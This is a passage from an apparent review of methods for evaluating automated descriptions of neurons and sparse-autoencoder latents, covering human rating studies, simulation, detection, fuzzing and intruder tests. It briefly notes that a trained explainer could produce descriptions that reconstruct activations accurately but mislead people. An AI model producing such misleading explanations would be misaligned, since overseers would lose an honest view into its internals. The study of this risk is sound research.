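Here *āᵢ* is the activation on image *i* and *c̄ᵢ* is that image's concept label, both after subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. Each image contributes one product, so we can estimate the average from a sample of images.

A random sample works badly because most concepts are rare. If 50 of 50,000 images show beagles, a random sample of 90 contains no beagle about 91% of the time, and the correlation can't be calculated. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore use importance sampling, a standard statistical technique that picks informative cases more often and corrects for it afterwards:

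1. SigLIP, the image-text model used in Linear Explanations, estimates for every image how likely it is to contain the concept.
2. The chance of drawing an image is roughly proportional to the size of *āᵢ* times SigLIP's version of *c̄ᵢ*. Images that strongly activate the neuron and seem to contain the concept come up most often.
3. Raters label the images in the sample.
4. Each image's contribution is divided by how much more likely it was to be drawn than in a random sample. An image that was 50 times as likely counts one fiftieth as much.

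The last step prevents the sample from favouring descriptions that match SigLIP's predictions. Wrong predictions about a concept make the estimate noisier but don't bias it. In simulations and a small study with real raters, this method needed about one-thirtieth as many images as random sampling to reach the same accuracy.

### Dealing with wrong answers

Raters also make mistakes. To measure how often, Oikarinen and colleagues chose five neurons with clear concepts, such as "lizard", and had nine people label each of 300 images. The raters' answers disagreed with ImageNet's labels 13% of the time.

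This error rate is a serious problem for rare concepts. If one rater labelled all 50,000 images for "beagle", they would correctly mark about 44 of the 50 beagles but wrongly mark about 6,500 other images. A majority vote among several raters helps, but each extra rater adds to the cost.

The researchers instead used Bayes' rule to turn the answers into a probability. Let π be the probability that the concept is present before anyone has looked, and η the error rate. If *k* of *m* raters say yes, then

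*P*(present) = π(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ / [π(1 − η)ᵏηᵐ⁻ᵏ + (1 − π)ηᵏ(1 − η)ᵐ⁻ᵏ].

The starting value π can be the same for every image (the study used 1%) or can come from SigLIP. The following table shows the results for a starting value of 1% and for a SigLIP estimate of 50%, both with an error rate of 13%.

| Answers | Starting from 1% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| One yes | 6% | 87% |
| One yes, one no | 1% | 50% |
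| Two yes | 31% | 98% |
| Three yes | 75% | 99.7% |

The formula treats two yeses as weak evidence for a rare concept and strong evidence for one that SigLIP already scores as likely, whereas a majority vote would count them as certain in both columns. With SigLIP's starting values, the formula needed about a fifth as many ratings as the other ways of combining answers.

Together, the two techniques cut the estimated cost of a study of 1,000 descriptions to $720. The same accuracy without them would cost an estimated $108,000, and having three people label every image would cost about $600,000.

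Oikarinen and colleagues revised these figures when the paper appeared at the computer vision conference CVPR under a new title, *Beyond Top Activations* (2026).

| | 2025 preprint | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons used to measure rater error | 5 | 10 |
| Rater error | 13% | 23% |
| Images per description | 90 | 180 |
| Raters per image | 2 | 3 |
| Cost without the techniques | $108,000 | about $90,000 |
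| Cost with them | $720 | $2,160 |

The saving fell from a factor of 150 to about 40, still enough to make such studies affordable. The rise in the error rate is more worrying. The rate nearly doubled when the researchers measured it on more neurons and images, so it probably depends heavily on which concepts people have to recognise. It also counts every disagreement with ImageNet as the rater's mistake, even where ImageNet's label is wrong. With an error rate of 23%, a single yes would raise a concept's probability from 1% to only 3%, half the figure in the table.

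The 2026 version also changed the sampling, spreading one fifth of the probability evenly over all images. Each image is now at least a fifth as likely to be drawn as in a uniform random sample, so its weight is at most five times what it would be in that sample. In the preprint, an image that SigLIP had misjudged could have a very large weight when, rarely, it was drawn.

### Five methods and 1,000 descriptions

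Oikarinen and colleagues used the techniques to compare five methods on 100 random neurons from a late layer of ResNet-50 and 100 from a late layer of ViT-B/16, giving 1,000 neuron–description pairs. The table shows the preprint's average correlations for both ways of setting the starting values.

| Method | ResNet-50, same for all images | ResNet-50, SigLIP | ViT, same for all images | ViT, SigLIP | Average |
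|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| MAIA | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| INVERT | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.12 |

Linear Explanations came first in every column, although Oikarinen and colleagues limited it here to a single concept. Its success therefore doesn't come from longer descriptions.

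In this comparison, SigLIP helps Linear Explanations write its descriptions, guides the sampling, and supplies the starting values in two of the columns. If SigLIP mistakes wolves for huskies, that mistake can raise the score of a description based on it. On ViT, Linear Explanations led CLIP-Dissect by 0.03 when all images had the same starting value and by 0.05 when SigLIP supplied it.

The columns without SigLIP's starting values are therefore the better test, but the leads there are less certain. For each network, the gap between Linear Explanations and CLIP-Dissect is less than two standard errors, assuming the scores are independent. Linear Explanations seems at least as good as CLIP-Dissect on these neurons, and is probably better. The order of the three lower-scoring methods is unclear because it differs between the two networks.

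The result for Describe-and-Dissect shows how much the raters' task matters. When raters saw only top images, they preferred its descriptions to CLIP-Dissect's by more than two to one. When they labelled images from the whole range, the two methods were about equal on ResNet-50, and CLIP-Dissect was clearly ahead on ViT. The studies also used different neurons, and the later one replaced GPT-3.5 with an open model in Describe-and-Dissect. But detailed descriptions would produce this reversal if they fit the top images well and the rest poorly. Oikarinen and colleagues give this explanation for both methods that use large language models, and add that these methods also fail outright more often.

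MAIA, the agent that runs its own experiments on a unit, was also expensive. Writing its descriptions of the 200 neurons cost about $181, and having people rate them cost about $144.

Before involving human raters, Oikarinen and colleagues ran eight versions of seven methods through the simulation test from the Linear Explanations paper, in which SigLIP predicts the activations from the description. They kept only the best five for the raters, which excluded Network Dissection and MILAN. They acknowledge that Network Dissection might do better on earlier layers or on networks trained on scenes, where the labels in Broden are more suitable. They also warn that crowd workers may favour simple descriptions because they can't recognise concepts that require expert knowledge.

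The simulation test ranked the five methods much as people did. The order was identical on ViT, but on ResNet-50, Describe-and-Dissect ranked fourth in the simulation and second when all images had the same starting value. The 2026 version estimates that using SigLIP alone gives an error only about 15% higher than the human study. SigLIP is therefore a useful substitute when money is short, although both kinds of evaluation depend on SigLIP to some extent.

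The best average correlation was only about 0.2. Rater errors lower the scores, but Linear Explanations scored only 0.24 on ResNet-50 and 0.30 on ViT in the simulation test, which has no human raters. A single concept leaves most of the variation in these neurons' activations unexplained, whichever method is used to choose it.

### How often researchers ask people at all

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, tried to count human studies across the whole field of explainable AI. They worked with a librarian to search the Scopus database, which covers published papers and preprints, and narrowed the results in stages:

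- 18,254 papers had "XAI" in the title or abstract, or a word such as "explainable" or "interpretable" close to "AI" or "machine learning".
- 253 of these also had "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "evaluation" or "interview".
- 237 of those remained after the researchers removed papers that were off topic.
- 128 of the 237 had tested their method with people. Three readers scored each paper.

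The title is based on a figure of 0.7%, which is 128 divided by 18,254. Nobody read 18,001 of those papers, and many human studies don't use the phrases in the search. For example, the abstracts of the studies by Borowski, Zimmermann and Oikarinen refer to psychophysical tests and crowdsourced ratings, and none contains "XAI" or the required combination of words. The search would have missed all three, both as human studies and as papers about explainable AI.

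Suh and colleagues found human tests in 0.7% of papers, and argue that the share would be only 7% even if their search were wrong by a factor of ten. Yet they also cite a survey of 300 papers from leading conferences in which about 20% evaluated their methods with users, nearly 30 times the rate Suh and colleagues found. The two samples contain different papers, but the share with a human study is probably well above 1%, though still a minority.

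The count of 128 out of 237 is more reliable because people read those papers. By that count, 46% of papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned something like a user evaluation did not test their own method with anyone. Some only compared its output with existing human labels, and others treated it as explainable by design.

Suh and colleagues also found that thirteen papers with human studies did not report how many people took part, and that some relied on two or three experts. Many only asked participants whether the method was explainable, or had them compare it with an obviously bad alternative. Counting human studies gives these the same weight as a study that collected 130,000 answers about 767 units, so a higher count would not by itself mean better evidence.

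### Using labels that people have already made

Researchers don't need new raters when they use datasets in which people have already labelled many concepts. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) used two such datasets to evaluate sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the activations of the image models CLIP and DINOv2. CUB contains bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as breast pattern, and COCO contains everyday scenes with labelled objects.

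They start from a concept and look for latents that match it. One latent may not be enough, because an SAE can split "striped belly" into a latent for stripes and another for bellies. Their procedure therefore builds a small group:

1. Count a latent as active on an image if its activation is above zero.
2. Choose the latent whose active images best match the images with the concept.
3. Set aside the images that this latent covers, and choose the latent that best matches the remaining ones.
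4. Stop at three latents, or earlier if another one doesn't improve the match.

The group counts as active when any of its latents is active. The match is measured by the F1 score, 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*) for precision *P* and recall *R*, and the final score is the average over all concepts. An SAE with more latents is more likely to match a concept by chance, so Klotz and colleagues subtract the score of an untrained SAE. The same problem gave wider layers more detectors in Network Dissection, whose score had no such control.

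The score was clearly lower for untrained SAEs and random activations than for trained SAEs. Three existing measures did not reliably separate them. The untrained SAE scored higher than the trained ones on one of these measures, which tests whether images close together in the original model stay close in the SAE.

A latent can also match a concept because it responds to something that tends to appear with that concept. To test for this, Klotz and colleagues used an image generator to change one attribute in a bird photograph, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one, or to remove one object from a scene. They discarded failed edits. Their second score is the average change in activity for the group matched to the added attribute, minus the average change for the group matched to the removed one. If the "spotted" group switched on in 50% of the pairs, the "solid" group switched off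 in 30%, and nothing else changed, the score would be 0.5 − (−0.3) = 0.8. Untrained SAEs scored close to zero.

The two scores sometimes diverged. On the bird photographs, TopK SAEs, a common type, matched the labels better as the number of latents grew to 2,048, but their score on the edited images peaked early and then dropped sharply. Across all the SAEs, the scores rose together for birds but not for everyday scenes. A good match with human labels therefore doesn't guarantee that a latent responds to the labelled concept. The correlations of Oikarinen and colleagues have the same limitation, since a neuron that responds to snow will also correlate with labels for "skis".

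Ready-made labels save money and let other researchers repeat the test on the same data, but Klotz and colleagues acknowledge that their scores can only be as good as the labels. The method also can't be used to score a free-text description unless someone has already labelled the concept it describes. If the annotators never marked shadows, a latent that responds to the shadow under a bird adds nothing to the score, even if a description of it fits well.

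## 2023–2024: Language models write and grade descriptions

Few text datasets label concepts word by word, the way Broden labels them pixel by pixel in images, and paid raters can't label enough text to cover hundreds of thousands of neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 both to write a description for each of 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL and to produce the concept labels for scoring those descriptions.

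### Simulating a neuron

The method has four steps:

1. Run 60,000 random excerpts, each 64 tokens long, through GPT-2 XL and record every neuron's activation on every token.
2. Show GPT-4 the five excerpts with a neuron's highest activations, as a list of tokens with an activation beside each one, and ask for a short description.
3. Give only the description and some new excerpts to another copy of GPT-4, the simulator. It predicts the neuron's activation on each token, on a scale from 0 to 10.
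4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and real activations. This is the simulation score.

The predictions can be fractions because each one is an average weighted by the probabilities the simulator assigns. If the simulator gives a 60% probability to 8 and 40% to 3, the prediction is 6.

Here is an invented neuron with the description "days of the week". The table shows four tokens from an excerpt that activates it strongly and four from a random excerpt.

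| | class | every | Wednesday | evening | chop | the | red | onions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0 | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted | 0 | 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is 0.98. But suppose the neuron responds to Wednesday and not to Thursday, and the random excerpt is "shops close on Thursday" instead. The simulator would predict 8 for "Thursday", the real activation would be 0, and the score would drop to 0.64. The description is equally wrong in both cases, but the score reflects the error only if the excerpts include "Thursday".

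### Why the excerpts are not a random sample

Most neurons are rarely active, so scoring excerpts chosen at random often contain no active tokens. If a neuron activates on one token in 10,000, five random excerpts contain an active token only about 3% of the time. Without an active token, the correlation is undefined. Bills and colleagues therefore also scored descriptions on a mix of five strongly activating excerpts and five random ones, a method known as top-and-random sampling.

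Atkinson and Feucht (2024) give another reason for scoring mostly on the strongest activations in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so no short description can predict all their activations. Scoring mostly on the strongest ones shows how well the method would work if each neuron had a single meaning. The random excerpts are meant to penalise descriptions that are too broad, but five are too few to do this well. Mixing strongly activating and random excerpts also creates a statistical fault, which a later section explains.

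### Low scores and a few high ones

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average score was only 0.151. Scores were lower for neurons in later layers and for larger networks. OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reports that over 1,000 neurons scored at least 0.8 and that most of these were "not very interesting". Human contractors wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

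Bills and colleagues checked the correlation in two other ways. They replaced a neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how much GPT-2 XL's output changed, a test that Oikarinen and Weng later adapted for images. This took a lot of computation, but the correlation was a reasonable substitute. They also asked people which descriptions they preferred, in case GPT-4's descriptions contained information that its copy could use but people wouldn't understand. People preferred the descriptions with higher scores.

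"Language models can explain neurons in language models" also searched for directions that are easier to describe than single neurons. It started with random directions in layer 10, had GPT-4 describe each one, adjusted the direction to correlate better with the activations simulated from that description, and repeated the process. These directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons, which suggests that neurons are often the wrong thing to describe. However, the procedure selected the directions for their scores, and a direction that is easy to describe may not matter to the network.

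The OpenAI summary lists limits of the method: a neuron may represent something that people have no word for, a description may fail on unfamiliar text, and the method doesn't cover a neuron's effects on the output. For example, a neuron that activates on full stops could be indicating that the next word should start with a capital letter.

The low scores were only partly due to the way GPT-4 received the data. In *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) replaced the long list of tokens and numbers with the plain text, followed by the words that activated the neuron most, which made the prompt less than half as long. The average score for random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125 with the weaker GPT-3.5 as explainer, but only from 0.121 to 0.124 with GPT-4.

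### Testing the best descriptions

Huang and colleagues tested whether the highest-scoring descriptions were true as written. They took a random 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8 and made two sets of sentences for each description:

- GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that match the description and put each one in a sentence. The neuron should activate on all of them.
- The researchers searched a large body of text for tokens that activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether each token matches the description. All of them should.

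A manual check found more than 95% of the sentences valid, and the rest were removed. The average precision was 0.64, meaning that the neurons stayed inactive on about a third of the examples that should have activated them. The average recall was 0.50, meaning that half of the tokens that activated the neurons didn't fit the description. Together these gave an F1 score of 0.56. Descriptions paired with random neurons scored zero, so the real descriptions contained information.

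Some errors show what a description missed. One neuron was described as "the word 'most' and words related to comparison", but it activated on "most" in "for most people" and not in "the most talented artist", where the word makes a comparison. Another, described as responding to reflexive pronouns, activated on "themselves" but not on "herself".

Huang and colleagues also trained a probe on the combined activations of neurons with similar descriptions. With 16 neurons, F1 rose to 0.73, but a probe trained on 16 random neurons reached 0.69. Most of the larger groups' success therefore came from the probe and the number of neurons, much as Hewitt and Liang had found with random tags.

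### How 0.8 and 0.56 can both be right

Much of the gap between the simulation scores and F1 comes from the choice of test sentences. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the description "year 2000 and 2001". If 1% of excerpts contain "2001", a random sample of five will include it only about 5% of the time, so the description will usually get a perfect simulation score. In a test set built from the description, half of the examples would contain "2001", and precision would be 0.50.

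The two scores also treat weak activations differently. Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero as active, so missing a weak response to "pizza" is as serious an error as missing a strong one. A correlation depends mostly on the strongest activations. Some of the low recall may therefore come from weak activity that few readers would expect a short description to cover.

Selection widens the gap further, because the best 0.6% of 307,200 scores will include some that were high by luck. Consistent with this, when Lee and colleagues used the same prompt to generate and score new descriptions for neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data, the average score was only 0.23, although they also used a weaker simulator.

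Huang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.1 between F1 and the simulation score. This is only weak evidence that the simulation score is useless, because all 300 neurons had simulation scores between 0.8 and 1, leaving little variation for F1 to correlate with. The simulation score may still separate good descriptions from terrible ones. But a high score doesn't show that a neuron responds to everything its description covers, which matters to anyone using descriptions to find the neurons for a concept.

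Vague wording makes such a test harder to apply. More than 30% of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Others, such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leave it unclear whether a question mark counts. Huang and colleagues suggest that descriptions might be better written in a programming language than in English.

### Do the described neurons affect the answer?

In their second test, Huang and colleagues copied activations from one prompt to another. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2000 is" with 2001. If certain neurons encode the year, copying their activations from the first prompt into "The year after 2023 is" should change the answer from 2024 to 2001.

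They found no task in which changing a single neuron altered the answer in this way, so they tested groups. For concepts such as numbers, verbs and locations, they selected the neurons whose descriptions of that concept scored best and copied the activations of the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, changing a verb's tense and naming a country's capital.

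On most tasks, neurons chosen by description had about as much effect as randomly chosen neurons. Neurons with descriptions about numbers had more effect than random ones, but much less than neurons Huang and colleagues chose by directly measuring which ones activated on the right tokens. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons chosen by that measurement accounted for 80% of the effect.

Neurons with a strong effect on the output could be found with a simple measurement of activations but not with the descriptions. This limits what the descriptions can be used for, but it doesn't contradict the paper by Bills and colleagues, who had never claimed that their descriptions covered such effects.

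### Detection and fuzzing

By 2024, researchers had SAEs with millions of latents to describe, and simulation was too expensive. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024, published at ICML 2025), Paulo, Mallen and colleagues replaced the predicted numbers with yes-or-no answers. They argue that this loses little information, because a latent is inactive on almost all text and most of the variation is between active and inactive.

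In detection, the scorer reads a description and five short texts and outputs 1 or 0 for each text to predict whether it activates the latent. In fuzzing, some words in each text are marked, and the scorer judges whether all the marked words fit the description. If the description is about American football positions, the marked words "tight end" fit, but "about" and "men" don't.

Both short prompts address the model as a meticulous linguistics researcher, give a few solved examples, and request a list of ones and zeros. The solved example for detection, with the description "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position", has the problem that Huang and colleagues had pointed out. The sample answer marks a text about a tackle and a guard as matching but not one about a defensive end, although none of these is a tight end.

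The research group EleutherAI, which developed the two tests, also saw them as a way to catch descriptions that are too broad. If a latent responds to "stop" only in certain contexts, a simulator that predicts activity on every "stop" can still get a high correlation, because the strongly activating excerpts contain "stop" only in those contexts.

The table shows the estimated cost of scoring 100,000 latents on 100 texts each, with two different models as scorer.

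| Method | Input tokens per latent | Llama 3.1 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 17,000 | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | 19,600 | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | 104,900 | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, token by token | 496,900 | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cheaper form of simulation needs the model's probabilities for tokens in the prompt, which companies don't provide for the best closed models. For those models, the realistic comparison is between fuzzing and the method in the last row, which costs about 30 times as much.

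Paulo and colleagues used the savings to test more of each latent's activation range. They scored each description on 100 texts that activated the latent, ten from each tenth of the range, and 100 that did not. Median accuracy was 76% for fuzzing and 74% for detection, compared with 51% for random descriptions.

Including inactive texts improves the test, but random ones are easy to reject. Most latents are active on less than 0.1% of text. A description that fits every text that activates such a latent, and 1% of the others, would score 99.5% in a test with equal numbers of active and inactive texts. But in 100,000 ordinary texts, it would fit 100 active ones and 999 inactive ones, so its precision would be only 9%. Paulo and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest drawing harder inactive texts from similar latents. The way software prepares the examples can also leave cues to the answer,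 as a later section explains.

### When the scores disagree

Paulo and colleagues compared the scores on 800 descriptions. They also had people rate how well 81 descriptions fitted particular texts, on a four-point scale. The table gives rank correlations and includes two other automatic scores. Embedding measures how similar a text is to the description, and surprisal measures how much the description helps a language model predict the text.

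| Score | With simulation | With human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Detection | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Simulation | – | 0.60 |
| Embedding | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | 0.15 | 0.34 |

Fuzzing agrees best with simulation because both depend on finding the right words, while detection depends on finding the right kind of text. One latent's description, "Verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, which is below chance. The scorer could recognise the marked verbs, but it could not use the description to tell texts apart because nearly every text contains such a verb.

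Fuzzing and simulation scores for the same description can also differ widely. A description of web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing scorer only had to tell marked links from other marked words, while the simulator had to predict which parts of a link activate the latent.

The scores also showed that the strongest examples can mislead the explainer, and that sampling from the whole range gave better scores on average. For one latent, a description written from the strongest examples mentioned only buffers that separate or protect things. A description written from the whole range added words such as "buff" and "Buffy", which raised the detection score from 0.74 to 0.93. For another latent, the strongest examples were clearly about food, but examples from the whole range produced a vague description about prepositions and articles,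 and the detection score fell from 0.89 to 0.54.

To cover effects on the output, Paulo and colleagues added an intervention score. They artificially raise a latent's activation while the network writes, then measure how much more probable the description becomes to a scorer that reads the result:

*S* = average of [log *p*(description | altered text) − log *p*(description | normal text)]

Some latents with poor fuzzing scores did well on this measure. One made the network write words about reputation, but the text that activated it had no simple pattern. A low score on the other tests can therefore mean that the description should cover the latent's effect on the output instead of the text that activates it.

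### Scoring a latent without a description

A low score can come from a bad description, a weak scorer or a latent with no clear meaning. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) removed the description to isolate the third cause. Its test, intruder detection, adapts a 2009 task in which people pick out the word that doesn't belong to a topic.

The rater sees five texts of 32 tokens each. Four activate the latent to a similar degree, and the fifth, the intruder, doesn't activate it. The active words are marked in those four, and random words are marked in the intruder. A rater who guesses at random identifies the intruder 20% of the time.

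Paulo and Belrose did the human trials themselves, on 56 latents from a small language model, SmolLM2. They found the intruder 65% of the time, and 78% of the time when the other texts came from the strongest activations. They scored above 80% on a third of the latents and below 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs, close to the correlation of 0.87 between two people's scores on a smaller set.

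The method can also show whether a latent's meaning changes with how strongly it activates. Paulo and Belrose chose all five texts from the same latent but took the intruder from a different part of its activation range. If latents only switched on and off, accuracy would stay near 20%. Llama 3.1 70B reached 51% when it looked for one of the weakest texts among four of the strongest, but only about 13% when it looked for one of the strongest among four of the weakest. Some latents respond to different things at different strengths, which weakens the argument for yes-or-no scoring.

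Intruder detection can show which latents are worth describing, as the image-prediction task did for vision units. It doesn't use descriptions, so it can't show which of two is better. A rater might spot the intruder from its oddly placed marks without understanding the other four texts. Running the test on a random network would show how much such cues help.

### Training the explainer

Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, went back to neurons and simulation but trained models for both jobs. They described all 458,752 neurons in the main processing layers of Llama 3.1 8B, with separate descriptions for strong positive and strong negative activations:

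1. GPT-4o mini writes many candidate descriptions from a neuron's top examples.
2. A small model, trained to predict activations, scores each candidate on 20 top excerpts and five random ones.
3. GPT-4o mini then trains on the winning descriptions, so that it produces good candidates more often.
4. For the final database, the trained explainer writes 25 candidates per neuron and the simulator picks the best.

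Selecting among candidate descriptions makes a large difference. For one neuron, five candidates scored between 0.01 and 0.86, and the highest-scoring one was the only one that mentioned word fragments such as "ab" in "stab" and "LAB". The whole process cost about $0.046 per neuron.

To compare the descriptions with human ones, one of the researchers spent six hours describing 100 neurons. The researcher scored highest of four experts, could see the simulation scores, and tried about three descriptions per neuron.

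| Simulator | Trained explainer | Human expert |
|---|---|---|
| Trained by Transluce | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B with OpenAI's prompt | 0.38 | 0.34 |

Both sides were scored on new excerpts, so choosing the luckiest of 25 candidates doesn't fully explain the explainer's lead. But the explainer had eight times as many attempts as the person, and the top row also favours it because the simulator had trained on descriptions from a similar explainer. The lead is small in the bottom row, which is a fairer comparison.

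Switching simulators changed the explainer's score by 0.23, almost four times the explainer's lead over the human expert in the top row. The rise from OpenAI's average of 0.151 to Transluce's 0.61 is therefore a poor measure of progress. The two projects also described different networks and used different mixes of excerpts.

Choi and colleagues cited Huang and colleagues' finding that automatic descriptions are often imprecise, but they still scored descriptions mostly on the excerpts that activated a neuron most strongly. People using the database found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. Choi and colleagues concluded that they needed a score based on precision, which Huang and colleagues had used a year earlier.

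### Explainers in 2025 and 2026

Newer methods often write several descriptions for each unit, since many units respond to unrelated things. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) also scores how varied those things are. *NeuronScope* groups a neuron's examples by meaning and describes each group separately. Even without its final revision step, it averaged a correlation of 0.453 in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B, with about five descriptions per neuron. That is three times OpenAI's average from 2023, but OpenAI used a different network and only one description per neuron, which can cover less of a neuron's behaviour than five.

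Scores with the same name also no longer always involve the same task. Van der Ben and colleagues, whose 2026 study found that rankings of latents can change between text samples, ask their simulator for one number per text instead of one per token. They also measure detection by AUC, whereas Paulo and colleagues report accuracy. Their detection prompt keeps the original wording, including an instruction about mislabelled tokens that doesn't apply because detection marks no tokens.

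Old methods for writing descriptions have also stayed in use. Neuronpedia, a website that collects descriptions of latents, has a page called *oai_token-act-pair* that shows GPT-4o using OpenAI's 2023 prompt format. Choi and colleagues had found that this format gave worse descriptions than marking the active words in the text.

Other explainers run experiments before giving a description. *Automating interpretability with agents* presents an agent that writes some texts that should activate a latent and others that shouldn't, checks the results, and revises its hypothesis. This addresses errors that don't show up in the top-activating examples, but it costs $0.39–$1.70 per latent, 8 to 37 times as much as Transluce's method.

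In Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* (2026), one copy of the model Claude describes a whole activation (all the numbers in a layer at once) instead of a single unit, and another copy tries to rebuild those numbers from the text. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. It could in principle produce wording that allows accurate reconstruction but misleads people, a risk that Bills and colleagues had checked for in 2023.

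## 2023–2025: Sparse autoencoders and their rivals

Descriptions of neurons got low simulation scores in 2023, which suggested that neurons might be the wrong thing to describe. That autumn, two groups published evidence for describing the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead. Part of the competition then shifted from writing better descriptions to finding units that are easier to describe.

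### Why a layer may hold more concepts than neurons

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studies a small language model in which one neuron responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The paper explains such neurons by superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction.

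A layer with two neurons has room for only two directions at right angles, but it can store three concepts if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first concept is present, the neurons' activations are (1, 0). Multiplying these activations by each concept's direction and adding up the results gives 1 for the first concept and −0.5 for each of the others. Setting negative numbers to zero then leaves the right answer. When the first two concepts are both present, each gives only 0.5, and when all three are present, the activations cancel to zero. Storing more concepts than there are neurons, called superposition, therefore works only if concepts rarely occur together. It also makes single neurons hard to describe, since both neurons here respond to more than one concept.

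Bricken and colleagues first tried to train networks without superposition, including some in which only one neuron could be active at a time. The neurons still mixed concepts. Suppose a network has a single on-off neuron and must predict the next word in four equally common contexts, each with its own next word. If the neuron detects only one context, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it detects either of two contexts, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so training favours the mixed neuron. The researchers therefore left the network unchanged and separated the concepts after training.

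### How an SAE separates them

An SAE takes the list of activations **x** from one layer, turns it into a longer list **c** that is mostly zeros, and tries to rebuild **x** from it. In the version by Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*,

**c** = ReLU(*M***x** + **b**) and **x̂** = *M*ᵀ**c** = Σ *cᵢ***f***ᵢ*.

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of the matrix *M* is one latent's direction **f***ᵢ*, and *cᵢ* is that latent's activation. Bricken and colleagues use separate matrices for reading and rebuilding, which helps the SAE tell similar latents apart. Training adjusts the matrix and the offsets **b** to minimise

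loss = ‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + α Σ|*cᵢ*|.

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty equal to α times the sum of the activations. Suppose one latent with activation 4 reconstructs **x** with an error of 0.3, while ten latents with activation 1 each leave an error of 0.1. If α is 0.1, the losses are 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 and 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.1, so training pushes the SAE toward using the single latent. The directions all have length 1, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by making them longer and the activations smaller.

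Nothing in this loss refers to people or words. Whether the latents are easy to describe is a separate question, which both groups tested.

### Strong and weak rivals in 2023

Cunningham and colleagues trained SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model. They used the residual stream, the running total of 512 numbers that each layer reads and adds to. GPT-4 described 150 units of each kind and GPT-3.5 simulated them, with the same top-and-random sampling that OpenAI had used. The SAE's latents competed with four other sets of directions:

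- The 512 numbers of the residual stream, taken one at a time.
- Random directions.
- Principal components (PCA), the directions along which the activations vary most.
- Independent components (ICA), directions whose activations look as little as possible like a bell curve.

The SAE latents scored much higher than all four alternatives in the early layers, but they were about level with ICA in layer 4 and had almost no advantage in the final layer. The individual numbers of the residual stream were no more interpretable than random directions. ICA was the strongest alternative, probably because it finds directions whose values are far from a bell curve, and the values of a sparse latent, usually zero and occasionally large, are too. ICA was also at a disadvantage because it was slow to train and so used only about four million activation lists, compared with 5 to 50 million for the SAEs.

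Cunningham and colleagues checked two ways the comparison might have favoured SAEs. A PCA direction is active on about half of all inputs and an SAE latent on far fewer, so they limited PCA and ICA to the same number of active directions per input as the SAE. This closed only a small part of the gap. They also scored descriptions on random fragments alone. All scores fell, but SAE latents still scored higher, especially in early layers.

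These were relative successes. The first five latents in layer 1, which nobody had selected for quality, scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. The SAEs also lost information. When Cunningham and colleagues replaced layer 2's activations with the SAE's reconstruction, the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 25 to 40.

Bricken and colleagues, at Anthropic, trained SAEs on a one-layer model with 512 neurons and examined one SAE with 4,096 latents. They mainly compared latents with neurons, which are a weak baseline if superposition is common. In addition to the automated scoring, one of the researchers rated 162 latents and neurons without knowing which were which. The ratings went up to 14 points and covered the rater's confidence, how specific the interpretation was, and how well it fitted both the activating text and the words that the unit made more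 likely. The examples came from the whole range of activations. The median was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, meaning that the rater could not guess what the typical neuron represented. This gap is too large to dismiss, although it depends on the judgment of one person who was involved in the project.

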